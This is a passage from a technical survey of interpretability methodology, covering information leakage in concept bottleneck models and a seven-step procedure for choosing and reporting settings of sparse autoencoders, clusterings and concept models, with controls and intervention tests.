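Here H is the uncertainty about the answer, in bits. In the beak example, knowing the correct concept leaves one bit of uncertainty between crow and gull, and adding the scores leaves none, so leakage is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. To estimate the two terms, a researcher trains one classifier on c and another on c and ĉ together. In tests on artificial data with a known amount of leakage, boosted decision trees estimated it most reliably, while random forests often gave negative estimates, even though leakage cannot be negative in theory.

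Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead withhold some concepts that they have labels for and check whether the scores reveal them. With n for a withheld concept,

withheld-concept leakage = [H(n | c) − H(n | ĉ, c)] / H(n)

Researchers kept 64 of the 143 concepts on the CIFAR-10 list and withheld the rest. The scores of a standard concept bottleneck model removed on average 18.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld concepts, beyond what the 64 correct values already revealed. An ordinary network with no concept training removed 19.8%, so the bottleneck had kept out very little of this extra information.

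High concept accuracy did not prevent leakage. On Shapes3D and MPI3D, another set of images of objects, every concept model identified its concepts with 100% accuracy, but the standard model's leakage was still 18.1% and 28.1%. Setting a minimum concept accuracy and then choosing by answer accuracy, as Koh and colleagues did for λ, is therefore not enough to prevent leakage.

### Five lists for the same robots

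Because researchers know the true concepts in the robot benchmark, they can use it to test directly whether accuracy identifies a good list. Skirzyński and colleagues compared the seven concepts in the true rule with four alternatives of twelve concepts each. The first alternative replaces the general concept of foot shape with six specific foot types, as annotators would if they had seen only those six of the ten. The second has the same twelve concepts, but the labels come from CLIP. A language model wrote the third, and the fourth consists of single words ranked by CLIP.

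For each list, they measured accuracy before any corrections and after setting every concept to its correct value. The energy-based model in the table learns the concepts and the answer jointly from one encoding of the image.

| Concept list | Standard, before | Standard, corrected | Energy-based, before | Energy-based, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concepts | 84.5% | 92.0% | 87.3% | 91.0% |
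| From annotators | 77.6% | 85.7% | 74.0% | 84.3% |
| Same list, CLIP labels | 71.9% | 53.6% | 83.8% | 72.9% |
| From a language model | 72.7% | 64.1% | 84.5% | 70.5% |
| Single words | 74.2% | 68.4% | 85.4% | 72.7% |

The true list gives both models their highest accuracy before corrections, but nobody has that list in practice. Among the other four, a researcher using the energy-based model would choose the single words, which lead the annotators' list by 11 points. After a person corrects the concepts, the annotators' list leads by about 12 points. For the standard model, the annotators' list is the most accurate of the four both before and after corrections, although this comparison is less controlled because the researchers used a label-free model for the three automated lists.

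With all three automated lists, both models became less accurate when given the correct concept values, which should help a model that uses the concepts as named. To find out why, the researchers rounded each of the models' predicted scores to 0 or 1. Accuracy fell by a similar amount even though rounding changed no concept from present to absent or the reverse, so the models had been using the exact size of the scores.

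This check is attractive because it needs no concept labels. However, rounding also removes legitimate information, such as the doubt expressed by a score of 0.55, and gives the final layer values unlike those it was trained on. A fall in accuracy after rounding is therefore a reason to suspect leakage, but it does not measure how much there is.

Label-free models behaved the same way on photographs. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, correcting 50 of the 143 concepts on CIFAR-10 lowered a label-free model's accuracy from 86.7% to 77.8%. The same number of corrections raised the accuracy of a model with binary scores from 86.8% to 89.3%.

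### Leakage from missing concepts

Accuracy may be a better guide to the concept list when the list is too short. A short list also makes leakage more likely. If the correct concept values do not determine the answer, training can reduce the remaining errors only by putting other information into the concept scores. Adding the missing concept gives that information its own score.

In *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) tested how shortening the concept list affects leakage on CUB. They measured leakage with an impurity score, which is higher when the model's concept scores predict one another differently than the correct values do. For a standard model trained on concepts and species labels together, impurity was 4.69 with the full list. It rose to about 13.0 when they removed a random half of the concepts and to 16.3 when they removed the half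 that best predicted the species. Removing the most predictive concepts increased impurity more, so adding concepts because they improve accuracy can reduce leakage. However, much of the increase also occurred when they removed concepts at random.

Makonnen and colleagues likewise found more leakage with 50 concepts than with 200. In that experiment they computed the concept scores with a formula instead of training a model, so the result is weak evidence of how real models respond to a longer list.

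Part of the benefit of a longer concept list can come from how leakage is measured. Label leakage cannot exceed H(y | c), the uncertainty about the label that remains once the correct concepts are known. Adding "dark wings" to a list with "has a beak" lowers this limit from one bit to zero if wing color identifies the species. Measured leakage then also falls to zero, even if the model still gives crows a beak score of 0.95 and gulls 0.85. The model may no longer use the beak score to predict the species, but "has a beak" describes that score no more accurately than before.

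A missing concept also limits how much corrections can improve accuracy. In the robot benchmark, 40% of the test robots had a type of foot that was not on the annotators' list. With every listed concept corrected, the standard model classified 77% of these robots correctly, compared with 92% of the others. Three other designs can pass information to the final layer outside the listed concepts, but they did not make up for the missing concept, and none outperformed an ordinary network without concepts.

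The evidence therefore favours neither long nor short concept lists in themselves. Adding a concept that is visible, correctly labelled and relevant should reduce leakage, but a phrase that matches nothing in the photographs only gives the final layer another feature to use for prediction. Either addition can raise accuracy, so accuracy measured before concept predictions are corrected does not show which kind was added.

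Correcting a model's concept predictions can better separate good concept lists from bad ones. Galliamov and colleagues replaced some of the CUB concepts with random ones and measured accuracy as they corrected more and more groups of concepts. Average accuracy across these steps fell from 54.4% with the original list to 46.1% with 32 random concepts and 32.1% with 64. Four random concepts lowered it by only 1.2 points, so the test is better at detecting lists with many bad concepts than lists with a few.

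### Binary scores

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 during training as well as use removes the channel in the beak example. Models with binary scores also stayed at or near chance in the shuffled-label test. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, binary scores lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on CUB, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100. Galliamov and colleagues report a larger drop on CUB, from 70.8% to 65.0%.

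Binary scores can still leak extra information, but only if some are wrong, because a score that always equals the correct value carries nothing beyond that value. Where correct labels exist, leakage will therefore show up as concept errors. Even a binary score that is wrong only 5% of the time can carry up to 0.29 bits of extra information, so the 112 scores in the bird model could carry up to 32 bits. Identifying one of 200 species takes only 7.6 bits. The 32 bits are an upper limit, and real errors are unlikely to encode information that efficiently. But Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues in which adding meaningless binary concepts improved accuracy.

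Sun and colleagues propose replacing the final layer with a fixed table of which concepts belong to which class, so that training cannot find weights that exploit odd scores. However, their training procedure labels each photograph only with concepts listed for its correct class. The concept labels therefore contain information about the correct class, and training may produce a "pointed beak" score that detects the classes with "pointed beak" on their lists.

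Rounding also discards genuine uncertainty about the concept. In one of Lockhart and colleagues' artificial datasets, all the points in one class were ambiguous, so uncertainty about the concept was a good predictor of the class. Binary scores gave an accuracy of 51.9%. The researchers then ran the concept network many times with random units switched off and averaged the rounded results. This raised accuracy to 95.2%, while accuracy on the dataset with the uninformative concept stayed at 49.7%. When they averaged the probabilities without rounding them first, the leakage returned, and accuracy on that dataset was 83.7%. They tested this only on artificial points and handwritten digits.

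### Information penalties

Almudévar and colleagues keep continuous scores but penalize anything in a score that the correct value of its concept does not predict. γ sets the strength of this penalty. The table gives the withheld-concept leakage, with accuracy on the answer in brackets.

| Dataset | No penalty | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% (99.9%) | 10.7% (92.7%) | 0.0% (24.9%) |
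| Shapes3D | 18.1% (100%) | 2.5% (100%) | 0.0% (30.1%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% (73.8%) | 18.0% (72.4%) | 17.6% (70.5%) |
| CUB | 3.8% (77.6%) | 3.4% (78.3%) | 2.4% (73.5%) |

On MPI3D, the listed concepts carry little information about the object's shape, which the model has to predict. Models that pass only binary concepts to the final layer reach 24.2% accuracy, so roughly 75 of the standard model's 99.9 points came from leakage. A researcher choosing γ by accuracy would reject the only version in the table that works as its concept names suggest. The penalty works much less well on CIFAR-10, where even the strong version lowers accuracy by three points and removes very little of the leakage.

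The Shapes3D row also shows how the two information measures can disagree. With a weak penalty, the scores contain almost no information about the withheld concepts, the colours of the floor and walls. But accuracy is still 100%, while binary concepts allow only 29.7%, so the scores must still contain the object's shape. The measure of label leakage would detect this, but withholding a few concepts tests only for information about those concepts.

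Almudévar and colleagues suggest choosing γ by measures such as the impurity score instead of accuracy. The impurity score does not require withheld concepts, and its rank correlation with withheld-concept leakage across the models they compared was between 0.66 and 0.90, depending on the dataset. But it requires correct labels for the listed concepts, which are usually missing when a language model wrote the list.

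Galliamov and colleagues also use an information penalty, but theirs often raises accuracy. On CUB, it improved the standard model's accuracy from 70.8% to about 72.7% and reduced impurity from 4.69 to 2.0. The results may differ because Almudévar and colleagues penalise all information beyond the concept, including whatever helps to predict the answer. Galliamov and colleagues penalise information about the image while rewarding information about the answer, so leaked information that helps the final layer can remain. They also found that some standard models retained less information about the image than the penalised versions, so the penalty may not work for the reason they give.

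Their penalty lowered impurity less than including the missing concepts did. With the most predictive half of the concepts missing, the penalty lowered impurity from 16.3 to 13.2, whereas the model with the full list and no penalty had an impurity of 4.69.

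## A procedure for choosing settings and reporting the choice

The same seven steps work for SAEs, clusters and concept models. The less demanding checks come first, and the researcher commits to decisions before seeing results that could influence them.

### 1. State the aim

How to judge a setting depends on whether the aim is to predict something, discover something or describe a model. For prediction, label accuracy on fresh data is the right score. For discovery, any setting that leads to a good hypothesis is acceptable, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its testing requirements. Describing a model requires evidence from the model's own outputs and from interventions on it.

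Writing the final claim in advance with a blank, such as "the classifier tells crows from gulls by ___", helps show which scores could support it. A score that doesn't depend on the classifier's answers can't justify any way of filling the blank. This step has failed if the results show only that a concept can be decoded, but the conclusion is that the network uses it.

### 2. Fix the range and the rule

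The range of settings can determine the explanation, as it did for the gene lists in Bensmail's study. Widening the range after seeing the results also creates more opportunities to get a good score by chance. One defence is to take the range from published practice. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, took every option from an existing implementation and registered the plan before the main run.

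The researcher should fix the decision rule too. Under the rule in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), the paper would keep its title if SAE latents did significantly better than a random dictionary of the same width in at least 12 of 16 comparisons. If the random dictionary was within noise of the SAE latents in at least eight, the paper would describe its contribution differently.

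Few people can set sensible thresholds without seeing any data. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) used one layer of the image model DINOv2 to develop its test, then fixed the thresholds and most of the controls before measuring three other cases.

If the best setting lies at the edge of the range searched, the range was probably too narrow. The researcher can extend it, but should report this as a second search and evaluate the new best setting on data that neither search has used.

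### 3. Separate the data

The procedure uses separate data to fit the method, choose the setting and report the result. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) used 60% of its text to train SAEs, 20% to decide which concept each latent stood for and 20% to test those decisions by intervention.

The separation matters more for SAEs than for most methods because SAEs have so many latents. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) warns that correlating each latent with task labels creates a severe multiple-testing problem. If none of 16,000 latents were related to a label, about 800 would still pass a test at the 5% level.

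If a score falls sharply between the second part of the data and the third, selection inflated it. A steady score doesn't rule out the wrong-target bias. The split can also leave too little data for the last test. In *Null Controls*, 191 of the 600 selected latents had concepts too rare in the final 20% to test.

### 4. Reject bad settings without task labels

Task labels bias the choice toward settings that pick up cues the model does not use, so it is better to rule out the worst settings before using the labels. For an SAE, the researcher can check decoder similarity, the loss increase and the share of latents that never activate. For clusters, they can check stability across seeds and how many clusters are effectively used. For a concept model, they can check whether each score matches the concept it is named after, which requires concept labels but not task labels.

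Checks on latent directions alone can mislead. *Carrying Feature Ablations* includes a control that shuffles an SAE's encoder weights among its latents but leaves every direction in place. Each latent then has a cosine similarity of 1 with its original, so a consistency score based only on directions would be perfect even though the latents respond to different inputs.

The thresholds should be loose enough to remove only clearly bad settings. If only one setting passes, choosing the thresholds amounts to choosing the setting. The checks are too weak if a random dictionary also passes.

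### 5. Run controls

A good score may come from the probe or the search over settings rather than from anything the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much of the score comes from the probe. Their main task was predicting each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the activations of the language model ELMo. In the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be tag 17. Grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their tags.

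selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Choosing by accuracy would pick the probe with 1,000 hidden units, which is ahead by 0.1 points and can memorise nearly the whole control task. Accepting 0.3 points less accuracy would give the most selective probe. Whether we choose by accuracy or selectivity also affects the choice of layer. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because words are easier to identify in the first layer.

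Later work has questioned this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task may be rather trivial and nothing like language, because it gives "love" only one tag, although the word can be a noun or a verb in real text. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that its own probe reached 74.5% accuracy on a control task. That probe ranked worst in the comparison by selectivity, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy comes only from the probe.

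A control task works best when it targets a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe predicted whether a language model's internal state would lead to a correct answer. The probe could have relied on the state's position in the text, since some positions succeed more often. The researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which keeps each position's success rate but removes any other link between state and label. The real probes still scored higher than the controls, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other, so position alone did not explain their success.

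Selectivity does not detect the wrong-target bias. If the photographs of crows and gulls had random labels, two clusters would predict the labels correctly about 50% of the time. The water clusters would have a selectivity of 90 − 50 = 40 and the wing clusters only 80 − 50 = 30.

Another control is to run the whole method on networks that have learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons* turns this into a significance test. The researcher makes B copies of the network with random weights, applies the same method to each and calculates

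p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

The search over settings is part of the method, so a researcher who kept the best of 20 settings for the trained network should also keep the best of 20 for each random network. With 20 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

The test can change a conclusion. Probes on every layer of the language model BERT classified the sentiment of film reviews far better than chance, but no layer's results were statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomly initialised copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. Layers that fail the test may still contain the information, since much of it is already in the input embeddings and survives a pass through random layers, but the probe's accuracy on them is not evidence that the network computed it.

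A random control should match the trained SAE in everything except training. The random dictionary in *Shared Coordinate System* matched the SAE's average number of active latents (123 against 128). But the median number for the random dictionary was only 50, and 11% of its latents never activated on the sample used to calibrate it, so part of the SAE's lead could come from those differences.

### 6. Intervene on the original model

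Settings that pass the controls describe something the network has learned, but the network may not use it. *Null Controls* tested for use by taking the 150 latents most strongly associated with a next word in each of four SAEs trained on small Pythia language models. It removed each latent's contribution and checked whether this hurt the model's prediction of that word more than its predictions of other words. This was true for 45% of the latents that could be tested, compared with 0.5% of control latents with similar activity but different associated words. A strong association is therefore informative, but more than half of the proposed interpretations failed the test.

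Some of those failures may be caused by the test itself, so it needs a positive control, meaning an intervention that ought to work. The researchers removed directions computed to affect the word in question. In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of these, and 40% of the real latents passed. In the larger one, the positive controls often had the wrong effect, so failing the test there is weak evidence against a latent. The pass rate was higher, at 65%, when the researchers switched latents on where they were normally inactive. If the positive control fails, the researcher needs to try a different intervention before rejecting any setting.

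It is also worth reading an intervention test as a statistical estimate, which is the main proposal of *The Dead Salmons*. On this view, an explanation is a simplified stand-in for the network that should give the same answers to a chosen set of questions. Questions can be about ordinary behaviour ("what does the network answer for this photograph?") or about interventions ("what would it answer if this activation were zero?"). The researcher decides which questions to ask, which explanations to allow and how to measure error D, and then looks for the explanation e with the lowest average error:

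L(e) = average over questions q of D(network's answer to q, answer from e)

The second decision includes the number of clusters or the width of an SAE, because these settings limit which explanations the method can produce. The researcher estimates the error L(e) from a sample of questions, so they should report it with a confidence interval. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error. Often several candidates tie for the lowest, and collecting more answers to the same questions cannot separate them.

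In the paper's small example, a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two internal nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. In one explanation only A matters, in another only B matters, and in a third both do. All three predict every output correctly. Preferring the simplest explanation leaves a tie between the first two, and since A and B are interchangeable, only an arbitrary preference could break it.

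Interventions do separate them. If the researcher sets A to 1 when X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the explanation with only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only A. When some allowed explanation is exactly right, adding questions can only shrink the set of perfect explanations.

In this example the researchers knew which interventions to try, but nobody knows this for a large network. *The Dead Salmons* warns that even when one explanation has a high interchange intervention accuracy, an incompatible one can score just as high. It cites *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations, some of them for random networks. If the method can match the parts of an explanation to the network's activations very flexibly, the explanation can score high even when it does not describe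 what the network computes.

An intervention test is therefore better for rejecting settings than for proving one right. When several settings pass, the researcher should look for an intervention for which their explanations predict different results. If no such intervention is feasible, the researcher should report all of those explanations.

### 7. Report how the explanation changes

Readers need to know whether another setting that did equally well would have led to a different conclusion. Mahale measured this for circuits, small parts of a network said to produce a behaviour, in this case GPT-2 Small's ability to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. Mahale combined options for seven choices, such as how to remove components and how to score a circuit, and used a fixed program to turn each circuit into a statement about the model. Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced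 a statement.

The measure of disagreement is the chance that two combinations picked at random give different statements. With N combinations, of which n_c give statement c,

flip rate = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41.1% of combinations, attributed the behaviour to the early layers. The next, from 28.5%, attributed it to the late layers. Agreeing on a single score for judging circuits would lower the flip rate only to 59.4%. Agreeing on the random seed would leave it at 73.1%, so repeating an analysis with several seeds reveals very little about the effect of the other choices.

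These figures are for one small model and one task, and some combinations did worse than others by a common standard. Including poor settings exaggerates the disagreement. *Making Uncertainty Visible* (2026), a guide to this kind of analysis in social science, repeats a warning that the analysis can include so many misspecified models that they obscure the valid ones. The flip rate is more useful when it covers only settings that passed the earlier steps.

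Suppose ten settings remain for the bird classifier. Seven lead to the claim that the classifier uses wings, and three to the claim that it uses wings and water. The flip rate is 1 − (7 × 6 + 3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or about 47%. The most common claim has a share of 70%, which is below 80%, the loosest standard that Mahale considers for regulatory documents.

Averaging the explanations would hide this disagreement. In Bensmail's study, the averaged gene list for 43 of 50 simulated researchers combined the genes of strongly and weakly penalised models more fully than any model the researcher had fitted. It is better to report the separate explanations and their shares, along with the range tried, the rule for choosing and the scores of the settings not chosen.

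### Accuracy-constrained selection

When only one setting can go into a product or a paper, a reasonable rule is to accept every setting whose accuracy is within a fixed tolerance of the best, then pick the one that does best on a measure of explanation quality. Differences in accuracy within the tolerance then don't affect which explanation is chosen.

Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025) provide a worked example in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*. They trained one image classifier to mark the patches of an image that matter for its answer, and trained another without this skill. They subtracted the second model's weights from the first's and added the difference, multiplied by λ, to the weights of classifiers for other kinds of images. A larger λ generally improves the explanations but lowers accuracy.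 They measured explanation quality by rank correlation with reference maps from Kernel SHAP, a slow method that hides different patches hundreds of times and records how the answer changes.

| λ | Accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 91.4% | 0.120 |
| 0.7 | 91.1% | 0.204 |
| 0.8 | 90.9% | 0.213 |
| 0.9 | 90.7% | 0.217 |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 0.219 |
| 1.2 | 89.4% | 0.218 |

They chose λ for each dataset by averaging the scores on the other nine. Selecting on explanation quality alone gave a λ of 1.0 or 1.1 for every dataset. A tolerance of half a point of accuracy gave 0.7 for eight of the ten datasets, and a tolerance of one point gave 0.9 for eight.

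The tolerance matters as much as the rule, and it should reflect an accuracy loss the user can accept. Yoshikawa and colleagues had already used 0.7 in their main experiments, and they say they settled on this rule and the half-point tolerance after seeing other results. They present the rule as an illustration, not as how they chose 0.7.

Their results also show that the half-point rule can pick too high a λ for a dataset that is unusually sensitive to it. The dataset of car models loses the most accuracy, 2.7 points at a λ of 0.7. But when it is held out, the rule picks a larger value, 0.9, because the other nine datasets seem to tolerate high values. Accuracy should therefore be measured on the dataset where the model will be used, which requires only ordinary labels.

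The explanation measure needs a control too. When the researchers trained the first model on maps shuffled between images, the resulting weights still achieved 96% of the improvement in rank correlation, but only 57% of the improvement in identifying the single most important patch. Rank correlation mostly rewards maps that look generally right, so the top-patch measure would have been a better basis for choosing λ. Separate tests that hid patches from the altered classifiers confirmed that the marked patches affected the classifiers' answers more than random ones did.

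In this example, λ changes the classifier, so the classifier's accuracy is worth protecting. Settings for an explanation of a finished model don't change the model's accuracy, so the constraint should be on output agreement instead. An intervention score should then be used to choose among the settings that meet this constraint.

### The rules applied to crows and gulls

In the earlier example, the wing clusters scored 80% for label accuracy, 100% for output agreement and 100% for intervention. The water clusters scored 90%, 74% and 0%. Four clusters, one for each combination of cues, score 90%, 100% and 100% if we pair each cluster with its most common label for label accuracy and with the classifier's most common answer for the other two scores. In this table, ties go to the option with fewer clusters.

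| Rule | Wings or water | Four clusters also available |
|---|---|---|
| Highest label accuracy | Water | Water |
| Highest selectivity | Water | Water |
| Label accuracy within 1 point of the best, then output agreement | Water | Four clusters |
| Label accuracy within 15 points of the best, then output agreement | Wings | Wings |
| Output agreement within 1 point of the best, then intervention score | Wings | Wings |

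A narrow tolerance on label accuracy removes the wing clusters before the explanation measure can count in their favor. It gives an acceptable result only if the range happens to include four clusters. A tolerance of 15 points works here, but only someone who already knew how the classifier worked would have chosen it.

The last rule also works when the two cues are nearly copies of each other, because both pairs of clusters then pass the first stage and the intervention score determines which pair is selected.

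### The three families compared

| Setting | Usual score | Typical distortion | Cheapest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of an SAE | Reconstruction, probing or a benchmark | The level of detail looks like a fact about the network | See whether the conclusion holds at the next narrower width |
| L0 of an SAE | Reconstruction or probing | Latents mix several concepts | Compute decoder similarity from the weights |
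| Number of clusters | Completeness or probe accuracy on the labels | Clusters follow the labels and not the network's answers | Compute the same score on the network's answers |
| Concept set | Accuracy on the answer | Concept scores carry information their names don't describe | Round the scores to 0 or 1 and see whether accuracy falls |

These checks need little or no extra labelling, and only the first may require training another model. They are meant to catch common errors early and do not replace an intervention test. Artificial data allow a further check on SAEs chosen by probing. Chanin's synthetic tests include labels for features that lie outside the SAE, and a probe that predicts these labels well must be combining other latents.

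For a concept model trained from scratch, the equivalent of an intervention test is to correct its concept scores and see whether its answers improve. Shuffling the concept labels before training is more thorough than rounding, but it requires training a new model.

### Costs and when to stop early

For clusters and probes, most of the procedure takes little compute. Researchers can reuse stored activations, and *The Dead Salmons* notes that several of its controls need at most one pass through the network. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained its control probes with ten shuffles of the labels and three model seeds for each case, which is practical because probes are small.

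SAEs take much more compute because each setting requires a training run. Five widths, five values of L0 and three seeds would require 75 SAEs. Researchers can instead train one seed for each of the 25 combinations, reject the worst without using labels, and train two more seeds for only the best three, for a total of 31 SAEs. Interventions can also require too many runs to do in full. Swapping activations between all ordered pairs of 1,000 photographs would take about a million, so researchers have to test a sample and report the uncertainty.

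Someone who only wants predictions can stop after the third step and choose settings by task score, provided the final data resemble the cases where the method will be used. Someone who trains a concept model from scratch can do the same if nobody will read or correct its concept scores.

When the goal is to describe an existing model, a task score is enough to choose between settings only if they are still tied after the sixth step or if the task itself depends on the model. A researcher who lacks the resources for the later steps can still publish the result of a task-based search, as long as they present it as a description of what the activations contain or as a hypothesis about what the network does.
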